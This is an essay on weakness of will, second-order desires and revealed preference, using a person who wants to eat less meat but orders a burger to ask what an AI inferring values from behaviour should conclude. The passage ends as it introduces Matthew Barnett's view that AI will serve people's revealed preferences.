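# Wanting to eat less meat and eating it anyway: weakness of will, second-order desires and what an AI should infer

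## What it means to want to eat less meat and eat it anyway

Many people who eat meat say they want to eat less of it but keep eating it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about this kind of conduct, which they call weakness of will or akrasia (Greek for a lack of mastery). Psychologists study it as an intention-behaviour gap, the difference between what people intend to do and what they do. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, in which case someone who keeps ordering meat simply wants meat. These traditions use overlapping words for different things, so it helps to compare them using one simple example.

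Dana is an invented example. She has read a fair amount about farms and the climate and has concluded that it would be best, all things considered, for her to eat less meat. In January she resolved to do it. Burgers appeal to her very much, and she wishes they did not. On a Friday in March she goes out with colleagues and orders a burger.

Dana's case involves four separate facts. She has a judgment about what it is best for her to do; a resolution, which is a kind of intention; and a desire about her own desires, which philosophers call a second-order desire. On Friday she makes a choice. People ordinarily describe any of the first three by saying "Dana wants to eat less meat", which causes a good deal of confusion because each can exist without the others.

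A person can judge that he should give up meat without intending to. The philosopher Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), describes a man who finds that every argument favours giving up meat, and who cheerfully admits that he has never intended to give it up and never will. The story doesn't require him to be sorry that he likes steak, either.

A person can resolve to eat less meat without judging that eating less is better. Someone might give up meat for February to win a bet, while thinking meat is fine. People also settle on a course of action without working out which is best. Holton thinks they do this often, usually because they lack time or resources, according to a review of his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

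A person can have the second-order desire without judging that they should eat less meat or resolving to do so. A man with a vegetarian wife might wish he could lose his taste for bacon because it would make the shopping simpler, even though he sees nothing wrong with bacon and has no plan to cut down. A customer who orders the lentil curry because it is the cheapest dish chooses a meatless meal without judging, resolving or wishing anything about meat.

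### Acting against one's own judgment

Akrasia is a conflict between the judgment and the choice. The standard modern definition comes from a 1970 essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson, which the survey article *Weakness of Will* quotes. A person who does x acts akratically (Davidson's own word is "incontinently") if and only if:

(a) she does x intentionally;

(b) she believes that she could do something else, y, instead;

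(c) she judges y the better option, all things considered.

If Dana accidentally adds a burger to her order by bumping the touchscreen, (a) fails. If she thinks every dish the kitchen serves contains meat, (b) fails. Clause (c) concerns her overall verdict. Almost anyone who orders a burger could name a reason against it without being akratic. The verdict also doesn't have to be correct. Philosophers traditionally speak of acting against one's "better judgment", and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* points out, the phrase means only a judgment about which option is better overall, whether or not that judgment is sound.

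Philosophers usually add two requirements to Davidson's three. The action must be free, which rules out compulsion, and the person must still hold the judgment when she acts, or else she has merely changed her mind. So whether Dana is akratic in March depends on what she thinks as she orders on Friday, not on what she judged in January.

Socrates denied that anyone could be in this position, and Davidson found the denial plausible. He held that a person who judges x better than y, and thinks herself free to do either, will do x if she intentionally does one or the other. This seems to make akrasia impossible. Davidson resolved the problem by distinguishing two kinds of judgment. "All things considered, the bean burger is better" is conditional, because it ranks the options in light of the reasons Dana has in view. "The beef burger is better" is unconditional, and only an unconditional judgment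 leads straight to action. When Dana acts akratically, she judges that the bean burger is better all things considered, but then judges unconditionally that the beef burger is better, and orders it. The two judgments are logically compatible, so she has not contradicted herself. But she has broken what Davidson called the principle of continence, the rule that one should do whatever all one's relevant reasons, taken together, favour.

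Robert Audi and Michael Bratman each objected in 1979 that Davidson's account allows for too little weakness of will. On his account, nobody ever acts against her unconditional judgment, so Dana could not freely order the beef while thinking, without qualification, that the beans would be better. Many people would say they have done this kind of thing.

### Breaking a resolution

Holton instead identifies weakness of will with a conflict between a person's choice and their resolution. Most philosophers had treated akrasia and weakness of will as the same thing, but Holton's 1999 article "Intention and Weakness of Will" argued that they are different. The abstract printed in Holton's *Bibliography* defines weakness of will as "an over-ready revision of one's intentions".

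The intentions that matter here are resolutions. Holton defines a resolution as an intention that functions partly to defeat contrary desires the person fears she may come to have. If Dana merely plans to eat at the Thai place and then switches because she fancies the Italian one, she is fickle at worst. But when she decided in January to eat less meat, she knew that burgers would still smell good, and she meant the decision to hold when they did. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes a resolution in Holton's sense as two intentions, one to follow a course of action and another not to let temptation interfere with it.

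Holton counts a broken resolution as weakness only if revising it was unreasonable. In his example, someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is extremely thirsty after one. Carrying on would be mere stubbornness. The desire that wins must also be of the kind the resolution was meant to defeat, a condition Holton credits to the philosopher Alison McIntyre. Suppose a blood test in March shows that Dana is short of iron, and she goes back to eating beef for that reason. She has revised her resolution without weakness. If she first thinks about iron while reading a burger menu, it looks more like a rationalisation, which Holton does not excuse.

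On these definitions, someone can be akratic without being weak-willed, or the reverse. Holton's cheerful carnivore is akratic whenever he eats steak, because he eats it freely while thinking that he should not, but he is not weak-willed, because he has no resolution to abandon. For the reverse, *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) gives the example of a second helping of ice cream. You judge it best not to have one and turn it down, but your attention keeps returning to the freezer. You remember that you skipped a helping last week, decide that you have earned this one, and eat it, now believing that you should. If you had also resolved to stop at one helping, you would plainly be weak-willed in Holton's sense, even though you never acted against what you thought best at the time.

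Holton thinks that temptation typically shifts people's judgment about what is best. If so, many people who look akratic when they eat a burger are not. Dana could easily have stood at the counter on Friday and judged, for a few minutes, that a burger was the best thing to have after a long week, as in the ice cream example. She would not then have been akratic on the strict definition, though she would have given up her resolution much too easily.

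Whether someone judges a lapse "unreasonable" depends partly on their own opinions. McIntyre's example, which Yao retells, is a newlywed who has resolved not to look at attractive strangers and then takes a second look at one on the bus. Whether you think that is weak depends on whether you thought the resolution was a good one. The same presumably goes for meat, so a colleague who found Dana's January resolution silly will see Friday's order as a return to good sense. Yao also doubts that weakness is such a serious charge, and reports little shame about failing to resist the bread before dinner.

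Holton also originally claimed that ordinary people use "weakness of will" to mean revising a resolution too readily. The philosopher Alfred Mele gave people a story about Joe, a smoker who judges that he should quit but never decides to, and 73% said that Joe displayed weakness of will. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, objected that Mele had asked only whether Joe displayed "any" weakness of will, which sets a low bar. But they also ran their own experiments, and Holton gave up the claim.

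In the first experiment, 97 people around the University of California, Santa Barbara, each read one of four stories. The story closest to Dana's is about Newman, who needs to lose weight, thinks it best to diet and plans to, but two weeks later gives in to a box of donuts that a co-worker brought in. Newman goes against both his judgment and his resolution, and 74% agreed that he displays weakness of will. When a character went against only a judgment, or only a resolution, agreement was 50%. May and Holton conclude that the everyday notion of weakness of will is a cluster, in which both kinds of failure count but neither is enough alone.

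The evidence is a little rough. Each story had only about 25 readers, and the stories differed in other ways (two were about adultery). When May and Holton tried again with four matching stories about skydiving, ratings were again highest for the character who went against both his judgment and his resolution, and lowest for the one who went against neither. But all the ratings were about a point lower on the seven-point scale, and even the highest was only around the midpoint. A third experiment suggested one reason for the lower ratings. People gave higher ratings when the character gave in to something bad, such as picking fights with immigrant kids, than when he gave in to pizza and a movie. None of the stories was about meat, but people's readiness to call Dana weak-willed may well depend partly on how bad they think it is to eat a burger.

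Because ordinary usage is this loose, it is safest to use "akrasia" only for acting against one's judgment, and to say "in Holton's sense" when referring to a broken resolution.

### Desires about desires

The discussion so far has left out Dana's wish that burgers did not appeal to her. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) provides the terms for describing it. A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as a desire for a burger or a desire to order the beans. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

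A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition, which means wanting to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example, according to notes from Pomona College, is a doctor who wants to feel the cravings his addicted patients feel so that he can understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. Similarly, a vegetarian chef developing a meatless burger might want to keep her craving for beef because she needs it to judge the recipe, but never want to act on it.

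Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one not to take it. He is unwilling because he wants the desire not to take it to be the one that moves him. He takes the drug anyway, and he can say that what moves him is, in Frankfurt's words, "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a wanton addict, who has the same two desires but no preference about which one moves him.

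On Friday Dana wants a burger and also wants to keep to her plan. The desire for the burger is her will, because it is the one she acts on. Her wish that burgers did not appeal to her is a second-order desire, but it is not yet a volition. She might wish it only because cravings are a nuisance, and not much mind which desire wins once a craving has arrived. If she does mind, and wants the plan to win, she has a second-order volition, and on Friday her will goes against it. (Frankfurt gives such volitions a special standing, as essential to being a person at all.)

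Even then, Dana differs from the unwilling addict in that, so far as anyone knows, she could have ordered the beans. The addict cannot help taking the drug, and an act that someone cannot help is not akratic in the strict sense.

People's second-order desires do not always match their judgment about what they ought to do. A man might think he ought to eat less meat and still hate the idea of losing his craving for his mother's brisket.

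### Five explanations of one burger

Nothing in the story so far settles what happened on Friday. At least five explanations fit.

- Dana lapsed. She had not reconsidered her January views in any serious way, and she ordered the burger regardless, either against what she thought at that moment or after talking herself round. Her feelings afterwards would be some evidence. Holton observes that the regret people feel at abandoning a resolution, to say nothing of the shame or guilt, is unlike the regret of having passed over another attractive dish.
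- She changed her mind. At some point in February she came to think, for reasons she would still stand by on a full stomach, that her eating less meat does little good. She meant what she said in January, and it is out of date.
- She never seriously held the wish. Perhaps she said in January what her friends were saying. Or she accepted the arguments, as Holton's carnivore does, and what she called a resolution was never an intention to do anything.
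- She had always allowed for it. "Less" is not "none", and a resolution to eat less meat puts no limit on any particular Friday. Holton notes that a smoker can consistently plan to smoke the next cigarette and to give up soon. Dana's position is easier still, because she can eat this burger and keep her resolution to the letter. Unfortunately people who invent an exception at the counter describe it in just the same words as people who made it in January.
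- Somebody else chose the meal. A colleague picked the restaurant, every main course had meat in it, and Dana took the one she minded least. Davidson's clause (b) then fails, and her order is poor evidence of what she wanted.

Someone who sees only the bill cannot tell which of these happened. An AI system that infers people's values from their behaviour often has the same problem, but one that talks with Dana will also hear about January. When the desire Dana endorses on reflection conflicts with the choice she makes at the table, should the desire take priority?

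## The view that meat eating is often weakness of will

If Dana ordered the burger against her own judgment, there is a simple case for giving the judgment priority. She knew what was best and failed to do it, so her order is evidence more about her self-control than about her values. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola argues in *Politico-Moral Apathy and Omnivore's Akrasia* (2015) that much meat eating is like this. She thinks many people can't find an answer to the arguments against eating animals, and that most of them still eat them.

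Aaltola (2019) defines omnivore's akrasia in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*. The person believes that, other things being equal, nobody should harm or kill animals for secondary reasons, such as enjoying the taste. She concludes that eating many, most or all animal products is morally indefensible, but she keeps eating those products even though she has alternatives.

The words "those very products" make the definition depend on the person's own views. Someone who objects only to factory farming can eat a free-range lamb chop without being akratic, while someone who also objects to dairy is akratic whenever she puts milk in coffee she could have drunk black.

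On Aaltola's account, an akratic person acts against a moral judgment, whereas on Davidson's she acts against a judgment about what is best all things considered. A person might think eating beef is morally indefensible but not think it best, all things considered, to avoid it, because she doesn't always put morality ahead of other considerations. If she ate beef, she would meet Aaltola's conditions for akrasia but not Davidson's.

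Psychologists usually discuss this behaviour as the "meat paradox", in which many people care about animals and also eat them. Aaltola distinguishes this from akrasia. The akratic omnivore has concluded that eating meat is wrong and eats it anyway, whereas someone in the meat paradox may be going against only a feeling. For example, a man might stop his car to admire some lambs and eat roast lamb that evening without ever having decided whether eating lamb is wrong.

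She concedes that neither idea explains meat eating in general, because many people eat meat in line with what they feel and think. She also doesn't consider akratic omnivores wicked. She says that most people, herself included, act against their convictions in some part of their lives, for instance by flying when they know it harms the climate.

### Four old explanations

Aaltola draws on Plato, Aristotle, Descartes and Spinoza to explain how people get into this state. None of them thought that animals had strong moral claims, so she uses only their accounts of how people go wrong.

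In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that people who seem to act against their knowledge have made a mistake of measurement. They give too much weight to a small immediate pleasure and too little to a larger later pain, which is why they eat and drink too much and regret it. His remedy is an "art of measurement" for comparing pleasures and pains correctly. Aaltola applies this to eating meat, except that the pain the diner leaves out is the animal's. She takes a second remedy, self-control, from Plato's *Gorgias*, and thinks it depends on knowing one's own motives.

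Plato's argument changes significantly when the suffering to be measured is an animal's. His glutton has a selfish reason to measure better, since he will have the stomach ache himself. A diner who measures a pig's suffering accurately still needs a further reason to care about it, because the suffering isn't hers. Better measurement therefore helps only people who already care, though those are the people Aaltola has in mind.

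Aristotle's akratic, or weak-willed person, knows what he ought to do but gives in to passion without believing that he should. Aristotle compares him to a drunk, and to a person with epilepsy, whose fits come and go. In Aaltola's version, the passion might be a desire for a cheeseburger, but it might also be a wish to fit in, or happiness at sharing a traditional meal.

This is probably the closest of the four accounts to what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. But Aristotle also calls the akratic person soft, because he gives way to things that most people can resist. That is hard to say of meat in a country where nearly everyone eats it, so Aaltola is gentler than Aristotle. She also takes from him, through the scholar Devin Henry, the idea that restraint needs the support of a competing pleasure. For someone tempted by bacon, that could be the pleasure of watching pigs root about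 in a wood, or a little enjoyment of her own moderation.

Descartes thinks the problem lies in attention and will. A person sees that something is good and then lets her attention drift from it, which Aaltola, following another scholar, calls an "akratic break". This could easily be what happened to Dana on Friday, since she had accepted the arguments about farms but was thinking about the smell when she was at the counter. Descartes' cure is what he calls generosity, a firm resolve to do whatever one judges best, combined with goodwill towards others. Aaltola would extend that goodwill to other species.

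Spinoza calls the power of emotion over people "bondage". He thinks that things close to us in time and place stir stronger emotions than distant things do, and so do opinions we absorb from other people. As a result, a person may see the better course and still take the worse. Aaltola thinks that marketing and custom stir up many such emotions about meat. She also adopts Spinoza's idea that moral knowledge moves people when it comes with joy. She complains that animal advocates often talk as if concern for animals were all sacrifice, and that their accounts of suffering can make people so miserable that they stop thinking about the subject and keep eating meat.

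These are all proposed causes, and Aaltola has little evidence about which of them operate at actual meals. She cites psychological research connecting moral judgment with executive function, the abilities people use to plan, direct their attention and hold back impulses. But she notes that hardly anyone has studied how executive function relates to the meat paradox.

### Moral training and nudges

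Plato, Aristotle, Descartes and Spinoza all expect the akratic to improve her character, which takes time. A canteen could make a quicker change by putting the vegetarian dish at the top of the menu. This would be a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Aaltola accepts that nudges can reduce meat eating, and she thinks they work best on people who already hold the relevant value, which makes akratic omnivores especially good candidates.

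She still wants people to cultivate their moral ability too. Companies that sell meat can also work on people's unconscious habits, and animal advocates may well lose that contest. She also dislikes viewing people as mechanisms for someone else to steer, when they could learn to deliberately match their choices to their values.

Her worry about the industry is partly a prediction, and she offers no trial in which moral training did better than a redesigned menu. Her worry about steering doesn't depend on trials, because a woman who eats the bean stew because the canteen listed it first has done what she judged best without getting better at acting on her judgment. She may still choose meat when she eats somewhere else.

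### What ethics professors eat

The blog post *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013) imagines an ethicist who reads Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for arguing against eating animals, along with the objections and replies. She concludes that eating meat is morally bad and teaches the material to her class, but she keeps eating meat as she did before. Her case helps answer the sceptic who says that people who eat meat never really judged it wrong, because she has thought the question through.

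The best evidence on whether such people exist comes from Schwitzgebel and Rust's *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). Early in 2009 they sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five US states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. The professors rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals such as beef or pork" on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good. Later they said how many times a week they ate such meat and whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal.

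Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about a particular meal because that answer is harder to fudge. This was a good precaution, since 21% of the professors who claimed to eat mammal meat once a week had eaten it at their last evening meal. If their claims had been accurate, the figure would have been at most 14%, or one day in seven.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
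| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating no mammal meat | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Ate it at that meal, among those who rated it bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Ate it at that meal, among those who rated it neutral or good | 52% | 37% | 51% |

People usually cite the comparison between groups, in which ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but not much less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. Akrasia is a conflict within one person, however, so what the professors who condemned it ate matters more. Across all three groups, 27% of them had eaten mammal meat at that meal, compared with 47% of everyone else. Their conduct therefore tended to match their opinions, though a sizeable minority had still eaten what they called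 bad. None of the twelve people who gave eating mammals the worst possible rating had done so.

Asking about one dinner also misses a lot of the meat people eat. Schwitzgebel (2010) reported in an earlier blog post about the survey, *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, that 32% of the professors who sometimes ate mammal meat said that eating it was bad. Among these meat eaters, opinions about eating meat had little if any connection with how much of it they ate. Together, the figures imply that more than half of the professors who said eating mammals was bad ate them at least sometimes.

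Many of these professors were probably not akratic, though. Their disapproval was often mild. The ethicists' average rating was 4.0, where 5 is neutral and 3 is "somewhat morally bad". Someone can think an act slightly bad and still think it worth doing, as people often do about taking a taxi when they could have caught the bus. The professors were also rating the regular eating of meat, and someone who thinks that is bad may see nothing wrong with an occasional steak. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2012) asked meat-eating philosophers whether they found the moral arguments not fully persuasive, or whether moral considerations didn't override others when they decided what to do. A yes to either question is a reason to doubt that a philosopher is akratic in Davidson's sense.

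Schwitzgebel and Rust considered several accounts of what moral reflection does. One is that it leads people to discover moral truths that then don't affect their behaviour, which is close to what Aaltola describes. Another is that it helps people rationalise what they were going to do anyway, in which case ethicists' opinions and conduct should match unusually well. On meat, ethicists' opinions matched their conduct about as well as other professors' did, which favours neither account. However, many ethicists condemned a food that they or their colleagues were eating, which counts against pure rationalisation.

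The American result did not fully replicate in German-speaking countries. Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed 417 professors there and again found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the great majority of issues. Vegetarianism was an exception, since ethicists held stricter views about it and reported behaving accordingly. Ethicists who condemn eating meat but still eat it may therefore be less typical of their profession than the American survey suggested.

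### People who cut down for health or money

May and Kumar (2022) report in *Harnessing Moral Psychology to Reduce Meat Consumption* that people in countries such as the United States and Brazil who try to eat less meat do so largely for their health. Aaltola's conditions exclude these people, because someone can worry about their cholesterol without thinking that anyone has wronged an animal.

This is a limit on her definition more than on the diagnosis. If the man judges it best, all things considered, to have the fish and then orders the ribs, he is as akratic as anybody. Aaltola herself compares omnivore's akrasia with overeating and idleness. Plato's account fits him better than it fits her own cases, since the pain he fails to count is his own. Much of her cure, such as generosity towards pigs, won't help him, however, because he was never thinking about pigs.

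People whose reasons are practical are also more likely to have honestly changed their minds. May and Kumar cite surveys suggesting that vegetarians are more likely to lapse if health is their only motive. They find this unsurprising, because dietary advice changes and people's bodies differ. Someone who cuts down on meat to save money can lose that reason overnight. If mince goes on sale at half price, she can buy it without showing weakness of will.

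Davidson's definition compares particular options, so it also has trouble with judgments about many meals taken together. One burger has almost no effect on anyone's arteries or bank balance, so a person could think, sincerely and correctly, that this one will do no harm, and think it a hundred times a year. She would act against her judgment about the year without ever acting against her judgment about the burger in front of her.

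### When the judgment gives way first

May and Kumar accept that weakness of will explains some meat eating, but they think most consumers are not convinced they ought to eat less. They work from an argument by the philosopher James Rachels. Its premises are that it is wrong to cause animals severe and unnecessary harm, and that eating meat typically causes such harm to animals on factory farms. Its conclusion is that eating meat from factory farms is typically wrong. Someone who wants to reject the conclusion can doubt either premise.

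May and Kumar collect evidence that people do doubt them, and that wanting to eat meat is part of the reason. In an American survey by Anthis, more than half of respondents believed that farms treat most animals well, and three-quarters said they usually bought humane products, although factory farms produce the vast majority of meat. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian found that students who had just eaten beef jerky thought cows deserved slightly less moral consideration than students who had eaten cashews did.

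An experiment with philosophy students also suggests that some people lack conviction more than willpower. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, whose study May and Kumar describe, randomly assigned more than 1,300 students to study either Rachels's argument or an argument for giving to charity. Those who studied Rachels's argument cut their meat purchases in the dining hall by about 7% for several weeks. The argument probably would not have made a difference if they had all already accepted its conclusion and lacked only the willpower to act on it. But studying it may have just reminded some of them of what they already thought.

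None of this evidence shows anyone changing their mind at a meal. The survey measured general beliefs about farms, and the students with the jerky had already eaten it. If a person softens her judgment only after the meal, to fit what she did, she was still akratic while eating. May and Kumar point out that people sometimes rationalise a decision before making it, but the studies of meat eaters don't show how often this happens at meals.

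People who have resolved to eat less meat are also an unusual group. They were convinced enough in January to make a plan, so it is more likely that their conviction lapses for a few minutes at a time than that most of them were never persuaded. May and Kumar allow for this when they describe belief in the moral argument as unstable and easily worn down by later rationalisations.

Aaltola admits in a note that Plato's account strictly describes moral confusion rather than akrasia, because a person whose emotions have muddled her knowledge is doing what then seems right. She keeps the word because Plato still addresses akrasia "broadly speaking". This use of the term is too loose, since confusion and akrasia call for different remedies. A confused person needs to think more clearly, which would not help an akratic person who already does.

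Aaltola could give a better reply using Spinoza's account, in which the akratic person sees the better course while taking the worse. Her view requires only that some meat eaters are like this, and the professors who condemned eating mammals but ate beef that evening may be examples.

She could also argue that the akrasia occurs earlier, when people choose what to learn about meat. Aaltola cites a study in which 27–28% of people practised "strategic ignorance" about meat, avoiding information that might threaten their choices. To avoid it, they must have had some idea of what they would find. Suppose a man thinks he ought to watch a documentary about pig farms but puts on something else every evening. He is akratic about the documentary, even if his ignorance then lets him eat pork without thinking it wrong.

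Even if Dana's judgment did shift before she ordered, her choice of the burger may not show what she values. If she came to think well of burgers only because she wanted one, we learn no more about her values from her new opinion than from the craving. But a motive behind a judgment doesn't automatically discredit it. May and Kumar argue that motivated reasoning can also lead people to eat less meat, as when someone's love for a dog makes her think harder about pigs. Dana's January resolution presumably had motives too, and some of them may have been no better than hunger. We should prefer the January judgment only if we have some reason, besides her not being hungry, to think she saw the matter more clearly then.

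### Other people at the table

Attributing meat eating to weakness of will can seem to blame individuals for something their society does to them. Aaltola largely agrees with this complaint. Following the philosopher Amélie Rorty, she suggests that akrasia may be primarily a social phenomenon, because institutions teach people both to care about animals and to eat them. In the earlier article, she insists that the choice to keep eating animal products is never only personal, and asks advocates to look at how marketing, education and the health system produce the desire for meat.

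She can say this and still hold that meat eating is often weakness of will, because the conflict between Dana's judgment and her order can have a social cause. The complaint has more force against the proposed remedy. If advertising and custom produce most of the akrasia, training millions of people in temperance seems roundabout, though Aaltola also calls for reforming the customs.

The social explanation raises a different problem if Aaltola takes it too far, because akrasia requires a free action. Explaining Spinoza, she describes meat eaters who carry on as if they were unable to stop. If they really can't stop, they are closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict than to Dana. Poverty can remove the freedom more plainly. May and Kumar point out that some people live where cheap meat is arguably a necessity, and these people don't meet Aaltola's own condition of having alternatives.

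Other people can also change what someone believes. May and Kumar use the term "social proof" for the habit of treating what others do as evidence of what is right. If Dana's parents, doctor and friends all eat beef, she may reasonably wonder whether she has missed a flaw in the argument against it. If she then eats beef because she has come to doubt the argument, she is not akratic, because their example has changed her judgment.

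So giving in to social pressure is only sometimes akratic. If Dana's colleagues tease her about the bean burger and she orders beef to avoid ten seconds of embarrassment, while still thinking the beans would be better, she is akratic. If her grandmother has spent the day making a beef stew, Dana may decide that, all things considered, eating it is better than hurting her. Dana would then be acting on her judgment, even if she still wishes her grandmother had made something else.

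## The view that what people choose shows what they value

Aaltola would treat Dana's order as a failure to act on her values. An economist might reply that the order is the best available evidence of her values. In January, Dana could say she wanted to eat less meat without having to give anything up. On Friday, she chose and paid for beef when beans were also on the menu.

When people risk little by saying something about themselves, they have little reason to check that it is true and some reason to say what sounds good. Many people think it is admirable to cut down on meat, so saying "yes, I'd like to eat less" makes the speaker look good. Some of the professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey seem to have understated how often they ate meat. Choosing a meal is different because the diner has to pay for it and give up the other dishes on the menu.

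*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) proposes an alternative to relying on people's choices, but grants that revealed preferences are hard to displace because they are "simple, universally applicable, robust, and high-resolution" as a source of information. High resolution matters a lot for meat. Suppose a beef burger and a bean burger both cost $12, and Dana orders beef. She still orders beef when the bean burger costs $10, but switches when it costs $7. Her preference for beef is then worth between $2 and $5 to her, a figure we couldn't get from her saying "I want to eat less meat."

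So the economist can accept that Dana is sincere. She may want to eat less meat the way many people want to play the piano, which they would very much like to do if it took no practice. She would have had the beans on Friday if they had tasted just as good, but she wasn't willing to have a duller dinner.

People's opinions can also fit their conduct once they explain them. In *This isn't a post about eating meat*, Kaplan-Moss writes that he thinks vegetarians are "mostly right" and nods along to most of their arguments, but still eats meat. He adds that they by and large overstate their case, because most of the environmental and social harm comes from industrial farming and not from eating meat as such. This reservation makes his behavior look less like akrasia, and a survey that asked only whether he agreed with vegetarians would not have shown it.

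However, the contrast between talk and choice is not so sharp. If Dana announces her resolution to the whole office, she will look silly when she breaks it, so her talk has consequences. People also choose food partly to impress others. Someone who orders the beans because her vegetarian boss is at the table is trying to look good, as people do when they give flattering answers about themselves.

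### What revealed preference assumes

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938 to explain what people buy without making claims about the satisfaction they feel. The theory's basic consistency rule, the weak axiom, is that someone who buys x when she could have afforded y will not buy y on another occasion when she could have afforded x. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if her purchases also avoid longer cycles, such as beef over beans, beans over fish and fish over beef, an economist can always give each option a score, called its utility, so that she bought the highest-scoring option she could afford every time.

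The theory's scores only summarise people's choices, so it assumes less about people than its critics sometimes think. It doesn't assume that they calculate, that they enjoy what they choose, or that they are selfish. A man who buys lentils for the sake of pigs reveals a preference for lentils, and so does a man who can't stand pork.

The view assumes that the chooser knew what was on offer, that her ranking stayed the same from one choice to the next, and that the economist has described the options correctly. Say Dana orders beans on Tuesday and beef on Friday, from the same menu at the same prices. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, unless she likes the two equally. The economist could say that her tastes changed, or that a burger at the end of a long week is a different good from a burger on a Tuesday. Either might be true. But an economist who redescribes the options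 every time can make any behavior look consistent, and then the theory rules nothing out.

Inferring what is good for Dana from her preferences requires a further assumption. Edelman observes that many fields make this assumption, including welfare economics and the design of recommender systems, and that its problems are well documented. In its list of common assumptions in AI research, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates the thesis that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences from the thesis that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. Someone could accept the first thesis and reject the second, since a friend could forecast Dana's orders perfectly and still not know what to cook for her.

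### Socrates and Hare deny that akrasia happens

Economists work on the assumption that people choose what they prefer. Socrates and the twentieth-century moral philosopher R. M. Hare went further, claiming that people always do what they sincerely judge best if they are able to. If Socrates and Hare are right, Dana's order shows what she judged best as well as what she wanted.

*A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* (2003) quotes a passage from the *Protagoras* in which Socrates argues against the popular view that many people recognise what is best but don't do it because pleasure or pain overcomes them. He replies that nobody who knows, or even believes, that a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. His argument assumes that the good is simply pleasure. If so, someone who does wrong because pleasure overcame him does wrong because good overcame him, which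 Socrates finds ridiculous. The only explanation left is the mistake of measurement that Aaltola borrows from him. That explanation doesn't fit Dana well, because her reasons for ordering the beans aren't about her own pleasure.

Hare's argument doesn't need the assumption about pleasure. The steps, as *Weakness of Will* sets them out, are roughly these:

1. The function of a judgment like "I ought to order the beans" is to guide conduct.
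2. A judgment guides conduct only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
3. Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me order the beans", answers that question.
4. So "I ought to order the beans" entails "Let me order the beans", and anyone who accepts the first must accept the second.
5. To accept a command to oneself sincerely is to carry it out, if the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.
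6. So if Dana is able to order the beans and doesn't, she doesn't genuinely judge that she ought to.

Hare holds that it follows from the meaning of "ought" that people do what they think they ought to do, if they can. This is a stronger claim than that conduct is good evidence of what people think.

Hare has two explanations for cases that look like akrasia. The person may be unable to act on her judgment, like Medea, who he thinks was helpless against her passions. Or she may be using "ought" in what he calls an inverted-commas sense. When she says "I know I really ought to eat less meat" while eating a burger, she means that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say she ought to. I suspect nearly everyone has heard "ought" used this way.

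These two explanations probably don't cover every case. The philosopher J. L. Austin described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert that had been divided to give everyone at the table one. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. Dana, too, could have asked about the sauces and compared the sides before ordering, and nobody watching would have thought her helpless. The inverted-commas explanation doesn't seem to fit a professor who has defended the argument against eating meat in class for years, since she is presumably not just reporting other people's opinions.

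To see which step a defender of akrasia should reject, it helps to split the argument as Davidson did, into two principles:

- If Dana wants to order the beans more than the beef, and believes she is free to order either, then she will intentionally order the beans if she intentionally orders either.
- If Dana judges that it would be better to order the beans, then she wants to order the beans more.

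Together, the two principles imply that she never intentionally orders beef while judging the beans better. Davidson kept both, and allowed for akrasia only by distinguishing her all-things-considered judgment from her unconditional one. Bratman's counterexample, which *Weakness of Will* retells, is Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. A friend supposes that Sam must think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't that stupid, and that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway.

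Michael Stocker and Alfred Mele reject the second principle. Stocker thinks that mood, energy and interest affect whether a person who judges something good also wants it. Mele says that the strength of a desire may not match how highly the person rates its object. For instance, someone may want a reward more than its value warrants because it seems close. Both views imply rejecting step 2 of Hare's argument. A judgment can guide conduct because it usually moves people to act, even if it doesn't entail a command that they must then obey.

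Hare objected to loosening the connection between judgment and action too far. If judging something best had no special tie to action, he said, then failing to do what you think best would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest nearby and picking up another. But akrasia does seem odd. Philosophers who side with Mele also have to explain why someone still acts freely when her desire is so much stronger than her judgment supports. These are real difficulties, but I think they are easier to accept than the claim that Sam doesn't know his own mind.

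We can give up the second principle and keep the first. Dana's order would then still show what she most wanted on Friday, which is what the economist set out to measure, but it wouldn't show what she thought best.

### What Barnett predicts about AI and meat

The gap between buying and judging also comes up in arguments about whose values advanced AI will serve. In February 2024, Matthew Barnett used meat as an example in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, while discussing whose goals AI systems will pursue if people solve the main safety problems. Barnett's answer was that AI systems will serve the mostly selfish revealed preferences of the people alive at the time, as shown, for example, by how they spend their income.

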